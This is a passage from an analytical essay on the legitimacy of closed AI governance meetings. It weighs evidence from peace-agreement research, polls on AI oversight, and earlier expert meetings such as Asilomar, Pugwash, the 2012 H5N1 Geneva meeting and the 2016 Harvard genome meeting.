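The last reply is that a wider guest list may change what the meeting discusses. Somebody has to discuss extreme risks, but the protesters at Bletchley Park called them remote and speculative, and wanted the government to tackle present harms first, as a foundation for managing future risks. Something like this happened as the summits widened. Hickok and colleagues describe how the agenda moved from the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park to the needs of poorer countries at New Delhi. They welcome the change, but someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might not.

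New guests don't always change the subject. The British government reported that participants at its side events broadly agreed with the summit's focus on advanced AI, though it was summarising its own consultation. Schumer held separate forums on work and catastrophic risk, and invited an official from the union federation AFL-CIO to the one on catastrophic risk. Some guests there argued that dealing with near-term harms would also help to prevent long-term ones. Company guests can change the subject too, as they did when they turned a discussion of national security into a request for funding. An organiser who wants to keep a meeting on topic therefore has reason to apply the same test of relevance to everyone.

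A meeting that keeps to extreme risk doesn't need an expert on every harm that AI causes. This narrows the objection about knowledge, but the moral objection still applies because choosing which risks deserve a summit is a decision that affects people. The objection about power also still applies, since companies have as much reason to influence rules on catastrophic risk as rules on hiring.

The critics' priorities have also changed since 2023, when many of them wanted to talk about something other than extreme risk. Part of Austin's argument in 2026 is that the companies themselves now warn of a chance of human extinction, while officials press them to go faster and most of the public would accept a slowdown. Inviting members of the public to a meeting like the September lunch might therefore add people who want more done about extreme risk than the officials there do.

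## Do agreements made without the people affected last?

Critics also predict that agreements made in closed meetings won't last, because people who had no part in an agreement have little reason to support it. Agreements on AI are too recent to test this. Peace agreements are a better test, because researchers have recorded who took part in dozens of them and whether the fighting started again.

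### Who took part, and how long the peace held

*Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) was the first statistical study of whether peace lasts longer when civil society has a role. It examined 83 agreements that governments and rebel groups signed between 1989 and 2004, in 40 civil wars. According to a summary by Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, groups such as religious associations, trade unions and women's organisations had a role in 28 of the agreements, and the risk of peace breaking down between the signatories was 64 per cent lower for these than for the rest. Peace counted as broken if fighting killed more than 25 people in a year.

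A difference of this size adds up over time. If an agreement without civil society has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten years. Cutting the annual risk by 64 per cent would raise that chance to about 69 per cent.

However, Nilsson counted civil society as included if the text gave it a role in drafting the agreement or in the peace process afterwards. A deal that two delegations made in secret would still count if it put churches on a monitoring commission. Her result therefore supports giving outsiders a role, but doesn't show that they need to attend the negotiations. Political parties also had a role in 22 of the 28 agreements, so their involvement may explain part of the result.

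Krause, Krause and Bränfors (2018), in *Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace*, used a stricter test. They counted only women who signed, because a woman can sit in a delegation without having a voice or hearing what the men agree in private. They also left out women who signed for international organisations or other outside parties. Women signed 13 of the 82 agreements made in 42 armed conflicts between 1989 and 2011. Those 13 came from six peace processes: El Salvador, Guatemala, Northern Ireland, Papua New Guinea, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia.

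The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model to compare how quickly agreements broke down with and without women's signatures. At any given time, a surviving agreement that women had signed was an estimated 5 to 10 per cent as likely to break down as a similar one they hadn't signed, depending on what else the model adjusted for. Before any adjustment, the chance of peace lasting 20 years was about 70 per cent if women had signed and 25 per cent if they hadn't.

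An effect this large is hard to believe from so few cases. The final accords in the six processes date from 1992 to 2003, and the data end in 2011. Four of the six had therefore been in force for less than 14 years, so the 20-year figure depends on very few agreements. One more relapse into war would have changed the estimates considerably.

Krause and colleagues also argue that women's participation could help agreements last because women delegates passed information to women's groups outside the talks, which then pushed for the agreement to be carried out. During Liberia's peace talks in 2003, activists sat outside the hall with placards and barricaded the negotiators when the talks stalled. After the war, when disarmament stalled too, they travelled to the camps and persuaded fighters to give up their weapons. The five comprehensive agreements that women had signed had a median implementation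 rate of 89.3 per cent after ten years, compared with 76.9 per cent for the other 29.

### Easier conflicts may admit more groups

Leaders who are ready to compromise may be more willing to let other people into the talks, and their agreements might have lasted anyway. Suppose 100 civil wars end in agreements, and half of the wars are easy to settle and half are hard. Agreements last in 80 per cent of the easy cases and 40 per cent of the hard ones, whoever takes part. Suppose also that civil society takes part in half of the easy cases but only a tenth of the hard ones. Then 22 of the 30 agreements made with civil society last (73 per cent), compared with 38 of the other 70 (54 per cent), even though its participation makes no difference.

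Nilsson partly addressed this problem by adjusting for factors such as a country's economic development and the length and intensity of the war. But this only accounts for measured differences, and no dataset includes a measure of how sincerely a president wants peace.

Krause and colleagues adjusted for more factors, including democracy, peacekeepers and the share of women in parliament and among rebel fighters, and the effect didn't shrink. The unadjusted figures imply a multiplier of about a quarter (ln 0.70 ÷ ln 0.25 ≈ 0.26), which is weaker than the adjusted estimates, so women don't seem to have signed mainly in conflicts that were easier in ways the researchers could measure. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few cases to test statistically for other kinds of selection. They point out that women reached the talks by different routes: as rebels in El Salvador, through both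 the rebels and the government in Guatemala, and through civil society in Liberia. This makes it less likely that one type of conflict explains the result, but leaders who are serious about peace could open the talks to women by any of these routes.

Their data also cast doubt on Nilsson's result. They measured civil society's inclusion by whether agreements had provisions about it, and found no reliable link with how long peace lasted. When they included all their control variables at once, agreements with such provisions broke down sooner. The two studies cover different years and define inclusion differently, so this doesn't refute Nilsson's result, but a robust effect should have been less sensitive to those differences.

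A more basic problem is that both datasets contain only signed agreements. Supporters of small meetings say that extra participants make it harder to reach an agreement, and talks that collapsed for this reason would appear in neither dataset. In *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations*, Wanis-St. John and Kew (2008) worry about excluding civil society but accept that doing so may streamline negotiations. Suppose small talks reach agreement 60 times in 100 and 50 per cent of those agreements last, while inclusive talks reach agreement 40 times in 100 and 70 per cent last. The small talks would produce 30 lasting agreements and the inclusive ones 28, but a researcher who looked only at signed agreements would conclude that inclusion was better.

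### Does a seat bring influence?

Thania Paffenholz led two projects in Geneva that compared peace processes case by case (IPTI 2014). The first, from 2006 to 2010, found that civil society could give important support to a peace process, but that the impetus usually came from political leaders and the warring parties. The second was about when people who join negotiations influence them. In a 2016 report on 40 peace and political transition processes, *Making Women Count – Not Just Counting Women*, Paffenholz and her colleagues concluded that women's presence alone did not make an agreement more likely. Processes in which women had strong influence did better at both reaching agreements and carrying them out. Researchers who already know that a process succeeded may be quicker to see influence in it, which is one reason for caution about this result.

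Ruby Miringka was the only woman delegate in Papua New Guinea's talks, one of the six processes that Krause and colleagues studied. She had strong links to women's groups but little effect on what the agreement contained. In Guatemala, by contrast, 82 civil society organisations influenced the peace accords mainly from outside the negotiating room, by sending proposals that the parties were free to reject.

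Even that much participation did not guarantee public support. In a 1999 referendum with very low turnout, Guatemalan voters rejected constitutional reforms that the accords called for. The accords also had the lowest implementation rate of the agreements that women had signed, at 70 per cent, although Guatemala has not returned to civil war.

### What happened after Oslo

The secret 1993 talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) are awkward evidence for both sides of the argument. In *Back-Channel Negotiation*, Wanis-St. John (2006) studied how Israel and the PLO used secret talks in the 1990s, partly by interviewing the negotiators. He defines back-channel negotiation as official negotiation that the parties conduct in secret, alongside public talks or instead of them.

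Public talks between Israel and the Palestinians began in 1991. Israel refused to negotiate with the PLO or with any Palestinian from East Jerusalem, so other Palestinians initially attended as part of Jordan's delegation. The talks produced no agreement in two years. In early 1993, Israeli and PLO negotiators started meeting secretly near Oslo. By August they had agreed to recognise each other and had finished a declaration of principles for limited Palestinian self-government.

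Wanis-St. John explains that, besides making concessions easier, secrecy lets each side in such a conflict start talking without publicly accepting that the other has a right to be there, and lets leaders avoid blame if the talks fail. But secrecy wasn't the only difference between Oslo and Washington. The Oslo talks included the PLO, which had the power to commit the Palestinians and had been excluded from the public talks, and the negotiators on both sides were closer to their leaders. We therefore can't tell from Oslo how much of the breakthrough was due to privacy and how much to better selection of participants.

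The declaration left the hardest issues for later: refugees, Jerusalem, Israeli settlements, borders and the status of a Palestinian state. The two sides kept using back channels, which played a part in five of the six major agreements leading up to the Interim Agreement of September 1995. Opposition grew in the same period. Hamas carried out suicide attacks, and Israeli settlers attacked Palestinian civilians and called Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin a murderer. The Israeli army, which had no part in the Oslo talks, took a harder line when it joined the next round, according to the Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour. Uri Savir, an Israeli negotiator, later said that relying on back channels had led to "a detachment from public opinion".

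Five weeks after the two sides signed the Interim Agreement, an Israeli opponent of the peace process killed Rabin. A separate secret group had just drafted a framework for settling the deferred issues, but after the assassination neither side thought it could reveal the draft. In May 1996, the opposition won the Israeli election, and the new prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, suspended and renegotiated troop withdrawals that Israel had promised.

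Wanis-St. John concludes that back channels help at first but do harm if leaders keep relying on them. Leaders anger the people they excluded if they carry out a secret deal, and lose the other side's trust if they don't. When implementation stalls, opponents have time to organise, and this tempts leaders to return to secret talks. He presents these as propositions for others to test, and thinks they only partly explain why the peace process failed.

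Including more groups in the talks might not have saved the Oslo agreement. Hamas and the settlers objected to the content of the deal, and including them might have prevented any deal. The stronger criticism is that the leaders did too little to win over undecided people. Pruitt (2008), who studied back channels in the Oslo process and Northern Ireland, thinks that relying on them can produce agreements with too narrow a base of support, but that leaders can avoid this by taking the time to build a broad coalition of the centre.

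Northern Ireland's peace process used secret contacts too, but its official talks included the Northern Ireland Women's Coalition. The coalition kept a wide network of women informed through monthly meetings, then campaigned for the agreement in a referendum. The two conflicts differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that the coalition's involvement explains the different outcomes, but the Northern Ireland process fits Wanis-St. John's advice to use secrecy early and reduce it as leaders build public support.

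Privacy can also affect who attends. Corredor and Anderson (2024), in *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust*, argue that the secrecy and limited trust of back-channel talks help keep women out of them. Organisers who need to prevent leaks are likely to invite people they already trust, who tend to resemble them. The group may then be narrower than the organisers intended, even if they chose privacy only to encourage frankness.

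### When do people accept a decision they had no part in?

Researchers can avoid some of these selection problems by describing different procedures to randomly chosen groups of people and asking what they think. Bernauer and Gampfer ran three such experiments on climate negotiations for *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (2013), and Gampfer describes them in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (2013). They recruited participants from several countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

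In the first experiment, participants chose five people to represent their country at the next climate conference. Most picked a fairly even mix of officials and civil society representatives. In the second, some participants saw a delegation of officials only, while others saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. They rated how transparent and representative the negotiations would be, and whether the delegation could get a good agreement. People who said they wanted civil society involved rated a delegation without it almost as highly as one with it.

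In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the delegation would change the following year. Ratings fell sharply when civil society groups were about to lose their places and rose substantially when they were about to gain places. People seem to react more to a change in who attends than to who attends. However, asking for a second rating straight after announcing one change may have made participants think they were supposed to react to it.

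If this result holds for AI, an organiser might lose little support by starting with a small meeting, but much more by shrinking a large one. The New Delhi summit admitted the public in 2026, so a later summit that went back to a hundred guests might look worse than the one at Bletchley Park did. A cynical host could also shut everyone out at first and then win approval by admitting a few.

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) studied how openness, as distinct from attendance, affects acceptance. They distinguish between letting people watch a decision being made ("fishbowl transparency") and explaining the reasons afterwards. People were more willing to accept how a decision was made if they learned the reasoning behind it, and careful explanations after a closed meeting could achieve much of this effect. Full openness did better only when it showed people arguing respectfully and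 rationally. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, a later paper by the same researchers based on experiments with descriptions of decisions in schools, called it naïve to expect more openness always to bring more acceptance.

This is another reason for closed meetings to publish their reasoning, not just a list of themes. But we can't learn from an experiment on acceptance whether the public should accept a decision. A committee that decided for selfish reasons could write a persuasive explanation afterwards, and people who hadn't seen the discussion would have no way to know its real motives.

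School decisions also differ greatly from decisions about catastrophic risk. De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that openness does less to increase acceptance when a decision involves trade-offs over human life and death. People may be uncomfortable hearing officials weigh lives against money, even if they know somebody has to do it. A meeting on how much risk of disaster to tolerate from an AI system would have to make this kind of trade-off. Organisers therefore shouldn't expect a livestream to reassure viewers, though the discomfort doesn't justify hiding the discussion.

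### Whom does the public want to decide about AI?

Recent American polls offer some support for expert meetings, but less for giving company executives a say. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey commissioned by a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults who should determine whether and how to develop such systems. AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, although people who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 72 per cent of adults said independent experts should test AI for safety.

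In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), researchers at RAND reported a survey of 2,000 American adults. Seventy-eight per cent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or higher out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, more respondents chose "none of the above" than any other single answer. More than half of the rest chose partnerships, either between several countries or between government and business. This is surprising because most respondents also thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

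Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people may also have chosen it because they distrusted every option. After adjusting for age, sex and views on AI, people with household incomes of at least $50,000 had more than twice the odds of the lowest income group of choosing either kind of partnership instead of "none of the above". The survey didn't offer unions, citizens' panels or anyone else who might speak for the affected public as options, so it can't show whether people would prefer them to experts.

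Most Americans want more AI regulation, but many don't trust their government to provide it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 per cent said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet in the surveys covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Americans trust their own government to regulate AI less than people in any other country do, while people in Southeast Asia are the most trusting. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. This trust probably depends on who is in office, so a president's backing may win over one party's supporters while putting off the other's.

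People who distrust government don't necessarily want companies in charge. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of Americans think technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products can be used, even if the government disagrees. Someone can want a company to refuse to help with mass surveillance without wanting it to write the rules for everybody else. These polls are about institutions in general, and people might judge a particular closed meeting differently once they saw its decisions.

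### From peace talks to AI meetings

The evidence on durability applies mainly to meetings that negotiate commitments. Most AI meetings make no binding agreement, so outsiders often have nothing to undermine. Two companies can successfully exchange safety test results even if nobody else supports the exchange. A panel that judges how dangerous a model is needs outsiders to believe its findings, but doesn't need them to carry anything out.

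Even then, AI has no equivalent of an armed group that can restart a war. The largest effects in the peace studies are on whether people resume killing one another, so they give no reason to expect that a trade unionist's signature would cut an AI accord's risk of failure by nine-tenths. Most closed AI meetings are also less secret than the Oslo talks were. Saeb Erekat, a senior Palestinian negotiator, favoured keeping journalists out of talks but thought that hiding the talks themselves let Israel look for a more generous Palestinian negotiator. The Bletchley Park summit kept journalists out of its talks but did not hide that they were taking place.

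Opponents can still undo an AI agreement peacefully. After Netanyahu won an election, his government did more to hold up the Interim Agreement than it could have done from outside the talks, and a future American president could drop the voluntary White House accord. An AI developer outside an agreement could also undermine it by building the kind of system the others had promised to delay. Organisers therefore have a practical reason to involve opposition politicians and rival companies, but not necessarily a nurse or a data labeller, who can't block the agreement alone.

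The affected public matters more when an agreement needs its cooperation for years. A rule about how laboratories protect their models from theft needs little from anyone outside the laboratories. But a long pause in AI development, like disarmament in Liberia, would depend on people who weren't there when the agreement was signed. Voters would have to keep supporting the pause while they gave up new medicines or cheaper services, and while companies kept telling them what they were missing.

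## What came of scientists' meetings on earlier dangerous technologies?

Most closed AI meetings bring together experts rather than warring parties, so earlier meetings of scientists about dangerous research may be a better guide to them than peace talks. Four useful comparisons are the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957; the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering; a 2012 World Health Organization (WHO) meeting on bird flu research; and a 2016 meeting at Harvard about building a human genome. We can trace what each group agreed and who, if anyone, acted on it, but four cases can't prove what makes a meeting succeed, especially since people remember these because they achieved something or caused a row.

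### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, known as recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and give people cancer. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. They also called for an international conference and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to set up a committee on the risks.

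*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants at the conference, which took place in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Of these, 83 came from American research institutions, companies and government bodies, 51 from similar organisations abroad, and 21 were journalists. The organisers limited attendance because they wanted "the most frank and searching analysis" of the risks. They invited scientists doing or considering the research, experts on its hazards, and people the session chairs picked. They did not seek official government representatives, and nobody attended on behalf of the public.

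The conference was therefore neither very small nor fully closed. Journalists heard the debates but agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. The organisers taped the sessions but promised participants that the tapes would be only an archive, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences to forbid copying. They also chose not to publish the proceedings, so the public learned about the arguments from reporters.

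Berg later argued that admitting journalists had increased public trust in the result. They were free to describe and criticise everything they heard, so readers knew that the scientists had quarrelled and changed their minds before they agreed. Berg was judging his own conference, and we can't know how it would have been received without the press. Still, the scientists disagreed openly in front of 21 reporters, which is some evidence against the view that experts need complete privacy to be frank.

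The participants at Asilomar agreed that most recombinant DNA research could restart if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good laboratory practice to isolated rooms with air locks and low air pressure. Biological containment meant using bacteria, and carriers for the DNA, that could not survive or spread outside the laboratory. Suppose a bacterium escapes in one experiment in a thousand, and a weakened bacterium that escapes has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. The chance of both is one in a billion, as long as the two failures are independent. The statement advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

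The organisers wrote the first draft at the end of the third day. In the final session, participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. The organisers then revised it to reflect the votes and written comments. Berg and colleagues say they left out the draft's fifth section partly because participants never discussed it. They attached their own outline of ways to monitor whether laboratories complied.

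The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended, and the NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* describes the conference's containment scheme as the model for them. Scientists had a strong reason to comply because the NIH could withdraw their funding, but it had no such power over private companies. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the research was safer than people had feared. Most expert meetings do not lead to rules that an agency adopts and later corrects.

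The narrow agenda made the agreement easier to reach. One of the five subject areas covered ethics and law, but the organisers set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people to concentrate on laboratory safety. Senator Edward Kennedy objected a few months later that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the pause. In his view they had made public policy in private, on questions well beyond their expertise.

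The public still joined the debate over recombinant DNA. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory and obtained a halt of several months to the riskier work. A panel of residents who did no such research then heard scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work go ahead, with some precautions beyond those the NIH required. This weakens the assumption that laypeople at Asilomar would have blocked the research or failed to understand it, though one city's panel can't show what they would have done.

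### The Pugwash Conferences

The Pugwash Conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others urged scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. No agency was waiting for the conferences' conclusions. Twenty-two people from ten countries, all but one of them scientists, attended the first conference in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. Seven were American and three were Soviet. They spoke in private, as individuals, and then published a statement. Later conferences were much larger, with smaller groups meeting between them.

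Ideas from the conferences reached governments through the participants. Guest and colleagues note that the Soviet scientists had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. This made them less free to disagree with official policy but gave them a better chance of being heard in Moscow. Some of the Americans had good connections too. Jerome Wiesner attended the 1960 conference in Moscow shortly before he became President Kennedy's science adviser.

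One of the problems they discussed was how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union, which suspected they would spy. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic stations that would record tremors without foreign staff. Within months, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up these "black boxes" in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out the stations and allowed underground tests to continue.

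Historians make a stronger case that Pugwash influenced policy on missile defence. From 1964, American participants argued that defences would speed up the arms race. If a defence can shoot down half of all incoming missiles, for example, an enemy who wants 100 to get through will build 200. Many of their Soviet colleagues at first found it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon. American and Soviet scientists kept discussing the issue at Pugwash and in a smaller joint study group, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

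The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives these contacts substantial credit for the change in Soviet thinking, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Missile defence was expensive and worked poorly, and they wanted to stop the system the United States was building. The scientists may have supplied an argument that became persuasive once circumstances changed. The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which the conferences shared with their co-founder Joseph Rotblat, shows how highly people regarded their work, but we can't infer from it what would have happened without them.

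The conferences' funding caused trouble. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born in Pugwash, paid for the first conference and supported several others. He openly favoured friendlier relations with the Soviet Union and accepted its Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Western scientists distanced themselves from him and looked for other funders, but a US Senate subcommittee still published a staff report in 1961 that treated the conferences as an opening for Soviet propaganda. This was part of the suspicion that cost some participants influence at home, and because the discussions were private, they had no full record to cite in response. Guest and colleagues advise organisers of AI talks between Americans and Chinese to seek non-partisan funding, so that neither side thinks the talks serve the other's interests.

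### Bird flu in Geneva, 2012

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. Publishing the experiments could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in the wild, but it could also help somebody start a pandemic.

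The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official documents from the dispute. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert committee that advises the US government, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board also wrote that society as a whole should help decide how to handle such research, and compared the moment to Asilomar. In January, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days.

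The WHO then invited 22 people to Geneva for a meeting on 16 and 17 February. According to the guest list in Avian Flu Diary's *WHO releases list of participants* (2012), six were directly connected to the two papers: Fouchier, Kawaoka, the head of Fouchier's department, an editor from each of the journals *Nature* and *Science*, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the work. Another six directed flu centres that collaborate with the WHO. Indonesia, Vietnam and China, where the virus had infected people, sent five guests between them. Wyoming Public Media's *The 'WHO's Who' Of Virologists Meet To Talk Bird Flu In Geneva* (2012) noted that only one guest was an expert on research ethics.

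The WHO kept the press out of the meeting. Keiji Fukuda, the official who ran it, said afterwards that the guests had to review sensitive unpublished data, according to CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction* (2012). They read the complete papers and the shortened versions under strict security. Fukuda said he had mostly chosen people who had been involved in the research, had helped supply the original viruses, or might help carry out a solution. The WHO asked them to find practical answers about who should see the findings and what should happen to the viruses, and not to debate the wider social questions.

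The group concluded that publishing shortened papers would not work. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries could see the missing details, then keep those details secret, and nobody could set up such a system quickly. A skilled scientist could also guess much of what was missing, because the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication of both papers, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. Until then, they wanted the pause to continue and the viruses to stay where they were.

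Fauci and Paul Keim, the chair of the American biosecurity board, were the two of the 22 who opposed full publication. Fukuda told reporters this at the end of the meeting, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). But the WHO's written report lists the preference for full publication among its "consensus points" without mentioning any disagreement. A government that read only that document would not have learned that the only biosecurity board member at the meeting had rejected the report's main recommendation.

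Peter Sandman, a consultant on communicating risk, told CIDRAP News that the guest list favoured scientists who would naturally oppose restrictions on research. The WHO also had an interest in protecting an agreement on sharing virus samples. Sandman argued that society should decide how much safety is enough, because the question is one of values, and that experts with "a horse in the race" shouldn't. He feared that the promised effort to inform the public would just defend a decision already made.

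### Why two expert groups disagreed

The American board and the Geneva group were both small and met in private, yet they gave opposite advice within two months, so neither size nor privacy can explain the difference. The choice of members may partly explain it, since the board included specialists in defence against biological weapons, while most of the guests in Geneva studied influenza or managed the response to it.

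The groups also answered different questions. The board weighed the harm of publishing the details against the benefit, and expected the government to find a way to pass them to scientists who needed them. The Geneva group considered whether anyone could do this in time, and decided that no one could. Someone who prefers shortened papers might still choose full publication if the only alternative is to keep the details from everyone, including the people who watch for pandemics.

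The board then changed its advice. At another closed meeting in late March, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The authors had clarified their results, and the majority now thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also feared that withholding the findings would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority still thought Fouchier's paper could help someone misuse the research. Unlike the WHO, the board published the vote and the minority's reasons.

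New information can therefore change a group's advice even when its membership stays much the same. But the board did not control who supplied that information. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that at its March meeting the board had heard too much from flu researchers with an interest in the outcome, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that the NIH denied this. The agency said that the researchers had come to inform the discussion, and that its staff had found no comment from Osterholm on the draft agenda they sent him beforehand.

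The US government accepted the board's new advice on 20 April, and both papers appeared by the end of June. The WHO had no power over either journal, but the Geneva meeting had already influenced them. *Science* had planned to publish in mid-March, but its editor-in-chief took the group's conclusions as a request to wait. In July, the WHO followed up with *Guidance for adoption of appropriate risk control measures to conduct safe research* (2012), which its staff prepared after consulting experts in human and animal health. The flu researchers' pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year, until January 2013.

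### The closed genome meeting, 2016

The organisers of the Harvard meeting were promoting a project to build all the DNA of a human cell from simple chemicals, and the guests discussed whether and how to carry it out. Endy and Zoloth (2016), in *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?*, explain that this had become plausible because the price of DNA had fallen from four dollars to three cents per chemical letter since 2003. A human genome has three billion letters, so the cost of the raw DNA fell from $12 billion to $90 million. Putting the result in a cell would still be a long way from making a person.

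The meeting took place on 10 May 2016. Endy and Zoloth wrote that about 150 people attended, mostly scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs, while the organisers counted 130 and said they included ethicists and government representatives. Boston Magazine's *Harvard Held a Closed Meeting on Genome Synthesis, and Experts Are Not Happy* reported that the organisers told guests in the invitation not to bring journalists or tweet about the discussion.

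The organisers' stated reason for closing the meeting was a paper awaiting publication in a journal, not a wish to help people speak frankly. George Church, the Harvard geneticist who was one of the hosts, said they wanted to avoid "science by press release", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did Harvard scientists hold a 'secret' synthetic genome meeting?*. He denied that the meeting was secret. The Conversation's *What does it mean for researchers, journalists and the public when secrecy surrounds science?* adds that the organisers had not originally meant to restrict the discussion, and that they recorded all of it on video. If so, they accepted the political damage of a closed meeting to protect the timing of an announcement, when they could have avoided that damage by waiting a month.

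Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, turned down an invitation and criticised the meeting in public. He and Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religious studies and bioethics, argued that people should discuss whether it was right to build a human genome before planning how to do it. Most attendees stood to gain if the project went ahead. Endy and Zoloth wanted theologians, philosophers and long-standing critics of the field to take part from the start. Endy was hard to dismiss as an outsider who feared the technology, because he had co-founded a company that made DNA.

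Endy and Zoloth also had a practical objection. After scientists built a polio virus from scratch in 2002, the controversy led to the cancellation of public funding for DNA synthesis, which hurt unrelated research. The two thought that building less controversial genomes would improve the technology just as well. This gives scientists a reason to care about public acceptance even if they think the public has nothing to add to the technical discussion.

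The organisers announced the project in *Science* on 2 June. NYU Langone (2016), the medical centre where one of them worked, said the organisers hoped to raise $100 million that year and had received $250,000 from the software company Autodesk. It also promised that anyone interested could take part. The organisers put the agenda, videos and a summary of the May meeting online. Their meeting the next year was very different. GP-write (2018), as the project became known, reports that more than 250 people attended, including artists, ethicists and members of the public. Legal scholars and bioethicists had prominent roles, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Gather for Genome Writing Conference, but Funding Is Scarce* (2017).

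Inviting more people did not bring in the funding the project needed. In 2018, the organisers dropped their immediate goal of building a whole human genome and decided to try to make human cells that resist viruses, as Scientific American's *Scientists Downsize Bold Plan to Make Human Genome from Scratch* reported. The controversy may have put funders off, but the project was also expensive and difficult, so it might have struggled even if the first meeting had been open.

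In 2025, the charity Wellcome gave £10 million to a British project developing tools to build human genomes. Wellcome's *Researchers take first steps creating synthetic human genomes* describes a programme of social research that involves civil society groups and runs alongside the laboratory work from the start. This is close to what Endy and Zoloth had asked for, though nobody has shown that their protest was the reason.

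### Size, privacy or someone ready to act?

| Meeting | Guests | Kept private | Agreed | Adopted? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, from 1957 | 22 at first, mostly scientists | Discussion | Statements and proposals | Sometimes, indirectly and years later | Soviet influence, partisan funding |
| Asilomar, 1975 | 155, including 21 journalists | Tapes | Containment scheme | Yes, by the NIH within 16 months | No public voice, narrow agenda |
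| Geneva, 2012 | 22, mostly flu experts and officials | Discussion and data | Delay, then full publication | Yes, after a US board reconsidered | Guests had a stake in the result |
| Harvard, 2016 | 130 to 150, mostly scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs | Discussion, until the videos came out | No joint decision; organisers launched a project | Launched, then scaled back | Ethics came too late, guests stood to gain |

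Neither size nor privacy separates the successes from the failures. Asilomar and the Harvard meeting were about the same size, but Asilomar led to national rules and Harvard to a project that soon shrank. Asilomar was also the most open of the four when it took place, and its conclusions had the most direct effect. Privacy mostly protected a journal article at Harvard, but it had a clear purpose in Geneva, where the guests had to read details that might be dangerous to publish, and at Pugwash, where Soviet scientists could hardly have questioned their government's policy in front of reporters.

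The outcomes fit better with whether a body was ready to adopt the meeting's result. The NIH had already formed its committee before the scientists arrived at Asilomar, and it funded many of the people who would have to follow the rules. In Geneva, the journals had agreed to delay publishing the papers, and the US government had a board that could review them again. Pugwash participants had to persuade their governments one adviser at a time, which took eight years for missile defence. The Harvard organisers needed funders who had not committed themselves.

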